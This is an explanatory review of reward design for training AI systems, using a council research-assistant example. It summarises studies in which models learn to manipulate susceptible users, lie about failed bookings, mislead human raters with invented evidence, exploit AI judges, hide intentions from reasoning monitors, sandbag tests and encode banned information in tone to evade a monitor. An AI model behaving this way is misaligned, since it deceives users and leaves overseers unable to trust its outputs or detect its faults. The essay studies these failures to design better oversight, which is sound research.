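Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns when user ratings are its only reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the model talked to these users, and the researchers trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. They repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

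Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-style conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user wanted encouragement. In another setting, the model tried to book a trip with a tool that returned an error the user could not see. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of travelling.

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

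To see why training favours this, suppose susceptible users give good advice an average rating of 0.6 and harmful encouragement 0.9, while other users give good advice 0.9 and harmful encouragement 0.1.

| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 0.894 |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 0.116 |
| Harmful encouragement for the susceptible 2% only | 0.900 |

The targeted policy earns the most, but only by 0.006. A developer who watches the average rating would hardly notice the change, even though the model now harms every susceptible user.

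The remedies Williams and colleagues tried were disappointing. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the training total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the trained model from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead. When a trained model was allowed to reason in writing before answering, its reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so reading it would not have been a reliable check.

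All the users in this study were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to be gullible, so the results don't show how many real people would reward such behaviour. They do show that a model can learn the behaviour even when very few users reward it, if it can identify those users. The same problem appeared in another developer's larger models, which had up to 27 billion parameters.

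### Paid raters

Paid raters can compare two reports on the same question and follow a written guide. They may notice that a report is misleading even though every fact in it is accurate. Another advantage, as Williams and colleagues point out, is that the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it. It therefore cannot adapt to one rater's weaknesses and can only learn tricks that work on raters in general.

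*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found such tricks when it measured how training on human feedback changes raters' accuracy. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten engineering and computing students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, which they could test by running it on their own test cases. The raters earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

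The researchers trained on three rewards. The first imitated careful human judgements of answers to questions about passages, and the second imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. The third, for programming, was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that raters mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

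| Reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, careful judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. With the first reward, the raters did worse than chance. The model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and consistent but untrue arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

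These figures also show how much less information an approval carries after training. If raters approve 80% of correct answers both before and after training with the first reward, they are 1.95 times as likely to approve a correct answer as a wrong one before training, but only 1.23 times as likely afterwards. Two approvals after training would therefore be weaker evidence of correctness than one was before.

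The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and raters with more time or better tools might have done better. A developer also can't rely on examining a model's internal states to detect the problem. Wen and colleagues tried a method that does this. It had detected deliberately planted faults almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance on the misleading outputs that ordinary training produced.

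For the research assistant, the obvious precaution is to give raters enough time to open the sources. The developer can also slip in reports with known errors and track how many the raters catch. These reports should come from the latest version of the assistant, because raters may still catch ordinary mistakes after the assistant has learned to make more convincing ones.

### AI judges

An AI judge can read every report in full and compare it with hundreds of pages of sources. It may notice an omission that a hurried rater would miss, but it has no first-hand experience of the subject, such as running a bus depot or talking to a local council. Because the judge is cheap to run, it can be used millions of times during training, which gives the system being trained many chances to find and exploit the judge's mistakes.

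*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gives recent evidence of how quickly this can happen. The researchers used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The researchers could identify the judge's errors by checking the final answers. The model quickly learned to exploit these errors, and its performance on the task got worse.

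They then added a critic, which argued against the model's answer before the judge decided. The judge stayed accurate throughout training, and the model reached a higher peak accuracy and kept it for many more steps. The researchers report that this recovered 45% of the performance gap. A critic can help a weak judge by pointing out errors that the judge could confirm but would not have found. But the researchers warn that without limits on the players, the critic may learn to exploit the judge instead. In the research assistant's case, the critic might learn to make sound advice look reckless.

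An AI judge can also read the model's reasoning as well as its answer. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, which found that a model trained against such a judge may learn to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning while still exploiting the task. The judge is then less useful for catching the exploitation it was meant to prevent.

Bergemann and colleagues also describe work by Qiu and colleagues (2026), in which a model's answer scores higher if it helps an expert model predict another model's answer. Training on answers ranked this way recovered most of the accuracy that deceptive training had removed, and the method worked better when the models under evaluation were larger relative to the expert. That is encouraging for a developer whose judge is weaker than the assistant. But two assistants that share a mistake can predict each other well, so it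 would be safer to use models with different training.

### Third-party testers

An outside laboratory can use private questions that the assistant has never seen and look for rare faults that few users would report. But the laboratory sees only what the assistant does during the test, so an assistant that recognises the test can do well by behaving differently until it ends.

Some evidence suggests that models can tell when they are being evaluated. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, in which leading models distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use well above chance. They also cite Anthropic's reports that one of its models became more aware of its grader during training, and that another can tell tests from real use when asked. METR, an independent testing organisation, reported in August 2026 that agents in a July test had tried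 to learn how the scorer worked.

A system may also score badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Bergemann and colleagues model a developer who uses test results to decide how much freedom to give a system. In their model, systems can hide abilities but can't fake them. Suppose the developer would allow a weak system actions of up to 0.9 on some scale, but a strong, more biased system only up to 0.7. The strong system can get the higher limit by deliberately failing a few questions.

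They prove that if bias rises with ability, testing is no better for the developer than setting a single limit for all systems. If bias falls with ability, a strong system has no reason to hide its strength, and the developer does as well as if it already knew each system's ability. A developer should therefore be careful about any rule that places fewer restrictions on systems with lower test scores, including a rule that sends only the highest scorers for further safety training.

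### When a system can influence what it learns

In all these examples, the system raises a score. A system that keeps learning from people while it works may also be able to change what the score rewards. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines when this is possible for a system that learns its reward function from experience while trying to maximise it.

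A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the system's actions can reveal but not change. A process is unriggable if nothing the system does can change the reward function it should expect to end up with, on average. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be manipulated.

Their main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as a goal. It is easier to succeed as a banker, so the goal of banking is worth 10 to the child and the goal of medicine only 1.

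| What the parents would say | What the child's choice of parent does | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, with even odds of banker or doctor | Reveals their answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answer is an independent coin toss | Decides the career if they disagree, but leaves the odds even | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Decides the career | Riggable |

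In the riggable case, the child asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues show that a system may even accept a loss under every possible goal to get the goal it prefers. Suppose asking the mother requires a long trip that takes away 2 points whichever career the child follows. The trip reduces the value of banking from 10 to 8, and of medicine from 1 to −1. The child will still make the trip, because 8 is better than the 1 that comes from asking the father.

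An unriggable process can also go wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether a system plays white or black at chess, and the system's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap this goal for wanting the other side to win. White and black are still equally likely to be the side it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the system makes the swap.

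The research assistant would be in the child's position if it could choose which expert reviewed its work and was then trained on that expert's standards. It could also influence the process by persuading the experts over several months that short, cautious reports are best. Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual remedy, in which the system learns the reward that the process would have produced if the system had followed a fixed default behaviour. A developer could approximate this by collecting the panel's standards before the experts have contact with the assistant.

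An uninfluenceable process can still produce a bad reward. In the debate experiment, the judge was fixed, so the model could not change the judge's standards, but it still found answers that the judge wrongly accepted. Fixing the evaluator in advance removes the incentive to change people's standards, but it does not correct the mistakes they already make.

### Judging an action the system did not take

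Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, propose a remedy for systems interfering with their feedback. In each situation, the system draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, and the evaluator judges the other. Training then adjusts the probability of the judged action.

Suppose the assistant can either flatter an expert or give useful advice. The expert thinks flattery deserves 0.3 and useful advice 0.8, but a flattered expert adds 2 points to the next score they give. Under ordinary training, flattery earns 2.3 and useful advice 0.8, so the assistant learns to flatter.

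Suppose that, under decoupled approval, the assistant carries out each action half the time. The expert is then flattered half the time, whichever action is being judged, so both scores rise by an average of 1. Flattery averages 1.3 and useful advice 1.8, so useful advice still leads by 0.5. Because the increase doesn't depend on which action is being judged, it acts like a baseline and leaves the average training step unchanged.

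Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples. The feedback is the distance between two blocks, which the agent can change by moving a block. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback was ever wrong by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
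| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

An agent with nothing to gain still disturbs the blocks in 6% of episodes (last row), so decoupling removed all of the tampering above that baseline in this version of the experiment. In a version with a different learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. The detector had worked well on agents that trained without it, but an agent that trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time.

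Much of the improvement came from having the agent maximise approval one step at a time, which reduced tampering from 78% to 18% even without decoupling. The agent can work this way because an approval score is the evaluator's overall judgement of an action, including its likely later effects. It then has no reason to look for the blocks, although it will still move them if they are nearby.

The guarantee assumes that interference adds the same amount to the score of every action. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real situations. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which specifically raise their own scores. If the assistant persuades the panel that smooth prose is a sign of expertise, smooth reports gain more than plain ones, and decoupling no longer cancels the effect.

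Decoupling has a more basic limit for language models. It prevents the action taken from corrupting the judgement of another action, but the evaluator still has to read the text being judged. The wording of a report can mislead a rater even if the assistant never sends the report to anyone. Decoupled approval would therefore not have prevented the results that Wen and colleagues found, and is more useful for an assistant that talks to its evaluators or can edit the files where the developer stores their scores.

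The method also makes the evaluator's job harder. An expert who judges a report that the council never received must imagine how the council would have used it, and cannot revise the score once the consequences are known. In the experiments, the evaluator was a program that had learned from the true rewards, and the agents trained for roughly 100 million steps. Human experts would be less accurate and could judge only a tiny fraction of that many steps.

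### Evaluators who have incentives of their own

The evaluators discussed so far try to judge well but make mistakes. Economists have also studied evaluators whose opinion is the standard, or who gain from a favourable verdict.

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) considers a worker whose manager can check his findings only against her own. Paying him for agreeing with her gives him a reason to gather evidence, but also a reason to shift his report towards what he thinks she believes. The firm therefore has to trade effort against honesty, and may do better with weaker incentives.

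For example, the assistant and an expert each estimate the cost of converting the depot, with independent errors of variance 1. The assistant also picks up a hint of the expert's opinion from the wording of the question, and the hint has a further error of variance 1. If the assistant is rewarded for how close its report comes to the expert's estimate, its best report gives a weight of 1/3 to its own estimate and 2/3 to the hint.

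| What the council uses | Error variance |
|---|---|
| The expert's estimate alone | 1.00 |
| The expert's estimate and an echoing report | 0.83 |
| The expert's estimate and an honest report | 0.50 |

The echoing report is about as accurate as an honest one, with a variance of 1 in both cases. It does harm when the council combines it with the expert's view, because it consists mostly of the expert's own opinion. Without the hint, the assistant's best guess at the expert's estimate would be its own evidence, so it would report honestly. The developer should therefore keep the evaluator's opinion out of the prompt and be suspicious if agreement with the panel rises while the panel learns less from the reports.

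*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) studies auditors who check a manager on behalf of a firm's owners. Internal auditors are better placed to find out what the manager did, but may collude with him. External auditors are independent but costly. The developer's staff are like internal auditors, because they know the assistant well but may want it to launch on time. An outside laboratory is more independent, but may not be fully independent if it relies on the developer for future work.

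Two AI systems can collude without agreeing to. Suppose the developer also trains the AI judge, and rewards it when users are happy with the reports it approves. The assistant and the judge then both earn more reward if the judge approves reports that please users but are wrong.

External audits can counter this. Suppose the judge gains 1 point for each flawed report it approves. An outside panel audits a random share of the approved reports, catches half of the flawed ones it audits, and deducts 20 points from the judge's reward for each one it catches. The average deduction for a flawed approval is then 10 points times the share audited, so if the panel audits more than 10% of approved reports, the judge loses more than it gains by approving flawed ones. A larger deduction would allow fewer audits but make the reward noisier.

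### What an evaluator is able to reward

Even an honest evaluator can reward only what it can observe. Bergemann and colleagues classify evaluators by how precisely they can measure the action and the state (the facts that determine the best action). For the research assistant, the action is its recommendation, and the state includes whether the town's routes suit electric buses. The table paraphrases their classification.

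| | State not measured | State measured coarsely | State measured exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action not measured** | Nothing | Beliefs about the state, as far as the measure can tell them apart | Beliefs about the state, but not differences in preferences or abilities |
| **Action measured coarsely** | Features of the action that the measure picks up | Those features, adjusted for the rough state | Those features, adjusted for the true state |
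| **Action measured exactly** | Any action, but with the same reward in every state | Any action, adjusted for the rough state | Any combination of action and state, which gives the ideal result |

A panel that reads the recommendation but knows nothing about the routes is in the bottom left cell. It can reward the assistant for recommending electric buses, but not for recommending them only in towns whose routes suit them. If its score also mixes substance with style, it measures the action coarsely and belongs in the middle row. Giving the panel route data or waiting for the consequences would move it to the right.

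The table shows what each kind of measurement makes possible if the designer can choose any reward, but not how much an improvement is worth. A reward that ignores the state can still work well if the system has full information about the state and always errs in the same direction.

### A biased evaluator who sets the reward

Bergemann and colleagues analyse such a case in a preliminary paper from September 2026, with a weak evaluator overseeing a strong system. In the bus depot example, suppose the right share of the fleet to convert is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The assistant knows the right share but prefers to recommend more, by a bias b. The evaluator knows b but not the right share, and has its own bias, w. The council's loss is the squared error of the recommendation.

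The developer can give the evaluator different amounts of power. It can let the evaluator either approve the assistant or replace its recommendation with a fixed share of 0.5. It can instead let the evaluator limit the range of recommendations or choose the reward. With w = 0.1, the formulas give the following losses for the council.

| Evaluator's power | Unbiased assistant (b = 0) | Biased assistant (b = 0.3) |
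|---|---|---|
| Approve or replace | 0 | 0.090 |
| Limit the range | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Choose the reward | 0.010 | 0.010 |

An evaluator who chooses the reward can deduct 0.4 points per unit of the fleet from the biased assistant, which then recommends 0.1 more than the right share, as the evaluator wants. By adding 0.2 points per unit, the evaluator introduces the same error in the unbiased assistant, which would otherwise recommend the right share. An evaluator who can only approve or replace the assistant is too lenient, because it also prefers large conversions. It approves the biased assistant even though a fixed share of 0.5 would reduce the council's loss to 0.083.

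With these numbers, the best arrangement depends on the chance that the assistant is biased. If it is below about 9%, the evaluator should only approve or replace. Between 9% and 12% it should limit the range, and above 12% it should choose the reward. But if the evaluator's own bias is more than about 0.29, letting it choose the reward is worse for the council than always converting half the fleet.

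Bergemann and colleagues then show that the developer can do better by offering the evaluator a restricted menu of rewards. Each reward cancels one possible bias in the assistant, so by choosing one, the evaluator in effect reports what it thinks b is. If that report is wrong, the chosen reward makes an absurd recommendation attractive to the assistant in some states. With w = 0.1, that recommendation could be to convert 180% of the fleet, which the evaluator dislikes as much as the council does.

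If the evaluator reports its true bias of 0.3, the assistant recommends the right share and the evaluator's loss is 0.010. If it reports 0.2, the assistant makes the evaluator's favourite recommendation 90% of the time and the absurd one the other 10%, which raises the evaluator's average loss to 0.056. The evaluator therefore does best by reporting its bias honestly. The developer only needs to know an upper limit on the size of that bias.

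This result depends heavily on the evaluator knowing the assistant's bias exactly. Suppose the evaluator underestimates the bias by 0.05. The menu then produces the absurd recommendation 5% of the time, and the council's loss is 0.036. If the evaluator could choose any reward and made the same mistake, the loss would be only 0.023. A panel that can judge the assistant's bias only roughly would do less damage with a simple reward, even though it would use that reward to push its own preferences.

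## Rewarding forecasts of an action's consequences

The transport experts could judge a report much better if they knew what happened after the council followed it. But a depot conversion takes years, few councils will carry out any particular recommendation, and a training run needs a reward for more than a million reports. Some outcomes are also too harmful to cause for the sake of training, such as real councils going bankrupt after following the assistant's bad advice.

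When an action's outcome isn't known in time for training, the developer can base the reward on a forecast of it instead. But the assistant may learn to write the kind of report that gets too high a forecast. The developer has three main options.

| Reward | When it arrives | How the assistant could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| The actual result | after several years | Make the measured result look good, for example by recommending a budget that nobody could exceed |
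| A person's forecast of the result | within days | Persuade the forecaster that the advice is better than it is |
| A statistical forecast from early results | after weeks or months | Raise the early results without improving the later ones |

Two papers from January 2025 appear to give opposite advice about the first two options. One replaces outcomes with an overseer's forecasts, and the other replaces an evaluator's forecasts with simulated outcomes.

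### Forecasts in place of later rewards

In tasks with several steps, ordinary reinforcement learning gives each step credit for the rewards that follow it. A system can therefore learn to plan ahead, but it can also learn to set up a trick in one step that raises its reward in a later one. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking. It requires at least two steps that raise the total reward together but not separately.

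Their method is myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA). The system takes one step, such as a turn in a conversation. An overseer then forecasts how useful that step will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what actually follows. Training adjusts the step using only

immediate reward + the overseer's forecast,

and the process starts again with the next step. Rewards from later steps never flow back to earlier ones, so any foresight the system gains from the reward has to come from the overseer.

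Suppose the research assistant proposes the criteria for judging its report before writing it. It can propose demanding criteria or easy ones. The figures in this example are invented.

| First step | Immediate reward plus forecast | Later reward for the report | Credit under ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding criteria | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Easy criteria | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

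Ordinary training favours the easy criteria, because they make a high score easy to get later, while MONA favours the demanding ones. If the overseer doesn't notice the trick and gives both proposals 0.7, ordinary training favours the easy criteria even more strongly, by 0.4. MONA then gives the assistant no reason to prefer either, so it proposes easy criteria about as often as it did before training. MONA can therefore help even when the overseer can't recognise bad behaviour.

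Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its current reward and forecast, but not any later state or reward. They acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think an action will turn out well. Other parts of training could also teach the model a habit of using multi-step tricks, which MONA would not necessarily remove.

### Three test environments

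The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training, using the same rewards for both. In the first environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. It got a higher measured reward than the model trained with MONA, but did worse on a separate set of good tests.

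Gemini could already solve most such problems, so the researchers left room for improvement by prompting it to act as a bad programmer. They think the prompt affected what the model explored during training.

In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application after reading only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality, although the monitor found almost no mentions of it. The model encoded nationality in its tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and as worrying for an English one.

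When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply and the MONA model's did not. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

This experiment is weaker evidence about monitors, because the monitor may not have caused the model to hide information. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, rewarding mentions of nationality, and the model still hid the information in its tone. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

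The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent earns 1 point for each block it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a block go in. The agent can get both blocks into the hole and score twice by pushing one in front of the camera first. An agent that looked only one step ahead, guided by accurate forecasts, pushed in a single block as intended. Agents that optimised over more steps learned to block the camera. With noisier forecasts, the agent needed to look further ahead to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise the researchers could find a horizon that gave good performance without cheating.

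*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures for neural-network agents from the original team's published data. The agent with ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%. These figures confirm the original result, but they don't come from a new run.

Heath's own experiments replaced the exact forecasts with learned ones. One small model estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it belonged to cheating, and the reward was the first probability minus the second. The best learned version produced no cheating, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. An agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to cheat, so this result is weak evidence about whether learned forecasts are safe. The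 runs were also short, with at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once.

### What the forecasts cost

A system trained on an overseer's forecasts can't easily learn strategies the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of a move the program AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Leading players thought it was a blunder and only later understood how good it was. MONA would probably not have taught the program that move. Similarly, the research assistant would get little reward for proposing to keep the diesel buses and redraw the timetable if the experts wrongly thought the plan hopeless.

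In Go, the reward is for winning, which is exactly what the designer wants, so there is no reason to accept this drawback. The case for MONA is stronger when the measured outcome is unreliable and an unfamiliar strategy might be a trick. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues proposed it mainly for systems whose plans people can't evaluate. For the systems of the time, they preferred better monitoring instead.

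The developer can also compromise by letting rewards flow back over a few steps instead of none. This usually improves performance but makes multi-step tricks more likely.

MONA's protection also depends on the size of each step. If the assistant writes the whole report without any response from the council, the report is one step, and MONA offers no protection against tricks within it, including misleading prose. Shorter steps, such as asking the council a question or proposing a budget, are easier to judge separately, but the overseer has to make many more forecasts.

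### Feedback after simulated consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that when users rate an assistant straight after a conversation, they are implicitly forecasting how well its advice will work. The conversation itself shapes that forecast, so training on the ratings rewards the assistant for making people too optimistic, even if they later regret following its advice.

The proposed remedy is reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). After the assistant gives its advice, a simulated user decides what to do. A world model (a model that predicts what happens next) then generates the consequences, and the evaluator rates the assistant after seeing them. The world model must not treat the assistant's claims as evidence about the outcome. Otherwise, the assistant could still raise its rating by describing a product as better than it is.

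The main experiment simulated a shop. A customer needed a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot could see the features of the three products. The customer got a utility of 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, the utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest suitable product gave a utility of 1.

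The chatbot was Llama-2-7B, a small language model. In most runs, a larger model served as both the evaluator and the world model. The ratings in the table range from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in reinforcement learning | Average rating | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After consequences from the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After consequences from the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

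The chatbot trained on immediate feedback got almost perfect ratings but gave terrible advice. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Its average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something without the feature they needed, when they could have scored 0 by buying nothing. The last row is encouraging for a developer without a better model to use as a simulator, because even rough predictions helped as long as the chatbot couldn't influence them.

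Liang and colleagues also tested two chatbots on 200 people, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on hindsight feedback. Right after the conversation, participants rated the chatbots almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the rating of the immediate-feedback chatbot fell to 2.65, while that of the hindsight chatbot was 3.71. The regret rate was 64% with the immediate-feedback chatbot and 23% with the hindsight chatbot.

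The shop is unusually well suited to hindsight because one fact settles whether a purchase was good, and the simulation can reveal it at once. A simulator of the council's depot would have to predict electricity prices, battery wear and passenger numbers years ahead, and Liang and colleagues accept that their simple simulation may not be enough for such cases. Their results are much stronger evidence against immediate ratings than for simulating complicated consequences.

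### Why both papers can be right

Farquhar and colleagues point out that hindsight feedback can bring back multi-step tricks. They tested this in the loan environment by replacing the overseer's forecast with the result of letting a frozen copy of a model finish the task. As in decoupled approval, the system's own later actions no longer affected its reward. But the system again learned to hide the nationality in its tone, because the frozen model used the hint to make more of the decisions that the biased data counted as correct.

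The two papers study different kinds of influence. In the shop, the chatbot changed the evaluator's beliefs about the products, but the measure of utility was sound. In the loan task, the measure rewarded discrimination, so an evaluator who looked at the results would reinforce the wrong behaviour. Basing reward on a forecast is safer than basing it on the result when the result is a poor measure of true value, but only if the system can't influence the forecaster's beliefs.

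Suppose the assistant can write three reports for the council. A frank report and a rosy one both recommend converting the depot, a project with a 0.60 chance of success. A third recommends a budget so large that the project is very unlikely to exceed it. The simulator counts a project as successful if it stays within budget, while the experts forecast whether it will leave the council better off.

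| Source of the reward | Frank report | Rosy report | Inflated budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who relies on the report | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Expert who sees the recommendation and the council's own data | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Simulation that ignores the report's claims | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The first expert rewards overly optimistic writing, as in Liang and colleagues' experiment, and the simulation rewards an inflated budget. The second expert avoids both mistakes, and their forecast is close to what MONA requires. It also addresses the problem of persuasive claims.

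The council needs a clear explanation as well as a good recommendation, but an expert who never reads the report can't reward clarity. The developer could use this forecast to score the recommendation and add a separate, lightly weighted score for the explanation. Farquhar and colleagues mention the opposite arrangement, in which the agent explains its action before the overseer makes a forecast, and warn that it can make single-step tricks more likely.

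### Predicting a late outcome from early ones

A statistical forecast doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the report. Medical researchers often use a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts a later outcome, such as tumour size in place of survival. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction. They use two sets of data. One shows how an action changes the early measurements, and the other shows how those measurements relate to the late outcome. In the simplest, linear case with one surrogate,

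predicted late effect = effect on the surrogate × late outcome per unit of the surrogate.

With several surrogates, the products are added together.

Researchers tested the method on a job training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and used data from three other sites to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predicted later employment. Six quarters of early data were enough to estimate the programme's average effect over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those of an estimate based on the actual long-term results.

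The method needs three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** who receives the action is random, or as good as random once the analyst accounts for known characteristics.
- **Surrogacy:** once the early measurements and those characteristics are known, the action gives no further information about the late outcome. Its whole effect must run through the early measurements.
- **Comparability:** the early measurements predict the late outcome equally well in both sets of data.

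Surrogacy is usually the hardest assumption to defend. Smaller classes, for example, may raise later earnings through social skills that test scores don't measure. The analyst also can't test the assumption with the two datasets alone, because neither contains both the action and the late outcome.

### A forecast that training makes wrong

Suppose the research assistant now has thousands of individual users, and the developer wants to raise their satisfaction after a year. In past data, each extra percentage point of users who returned in week one predicted half a point more satisfaction. The developer therefore rewards the assistant with half a point for each percentage point of users who return. Training raises the return rate by 10 percentage points, so the developer forecasts that satisfaction will rise by 5 points. A year later, satisfaction hasn't changed, because the assistant had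 learned to send notifications that brought users back without making them more satisfied.

In the past, people came back because their first report was useful. Suppose each unit of usefulness raised the return rate by 2 points and satisfaction by 1 point. Each extra point in the return rate then predicted half a point more satisfaction, but only because usefulness raised both. Notifications raise the return rate without making anything more useful.

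| Change in the assistant | Return in week one | Reward | Yearly satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 more units of usefulness | +10 | +5 | +5 |
| Notifications | +10 | +5 | 0 |

Both changes receive the same reward, so training will tend to produce whichever is easier to learn. Surrogacy fails here because two users who return equally often can now differ in how satisfied they are likely to be. A user who receives notifications would have returned 10 points less often without them, and will on average be 5 points less satisfied than one who returns just as often unprompted.

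In the table, there is no second path from notifications to satisfaction. If there were one, and returning really did add 5 points while annoyance at the notifications took 5 away, the result would again be zero. Adding an early measure of annoyance, such as how many people mute the assistant, could then correct the forecast. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that a surrogate can mislead even if it carries the action's whole effect, when some hidden factor, here usefulness, affects both the early and late outcomes. In the worst case, known as the surrogate paradox, the early outcome improves while the late one gets worse.

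An experiment would reveal the problem in either case. If the developer sends notifications to a random group of users and follows them for a year, return goes up by 10 points and satisfaction doesn't change, so the right multiplier for notifications is zero. A similar experiment with better reports gives a multiplier of one half, so no single multiplier is right for every kind of change.

### What online platforms have found

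Companies that run websites and apps face this problem when they test a change for two weeks but care about its effects over the next year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The experts agreed that early and late effects usually point in the same direction, and that the early effect on a measure is often hard to beat as a predictor of the late effect on that same measure. Systematic public evidence is scarce, though, because few platforms run long experiments.

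Some of the best evidence comes from *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), a study at Netflix that compared an index's forecasts of two-month results with the measured results. The two agreed in about 95% of comparisons. But even an index that never found an effect would have agreed in about 79% of them, because that share of the two-month results was not statistically significant. Of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% would also have passed based on the two-month result. The index missed 35% of the changes that the two-month result supported.

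The short-term effect of a change sometimes reverses later, often when the change affects the quality of what people see. Sigerson and colleagues describe an experiment at Facebook that removed less relevant notifications. People spent less time on the site at first, but after a year they were spending more than the comparison group. In another Facebook experiment, some users saw a feed without several quality filters, including one for clickbait. They were more active after one month but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had passed the comparison group's.

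These cases matter more for training than their rarity suggests. Platform engineers usually propose a change because they think it will improve the product, then use the forecast to check it. A trained system searches for whatever raises the forecast, so it is more likely to find the exceptions. Sigerson and colleagues report a similar worry from one expert. A team might learn that engagement after 7 days predicts engagement after 60, and then send notifications every 7 days, which breaks the relationship.

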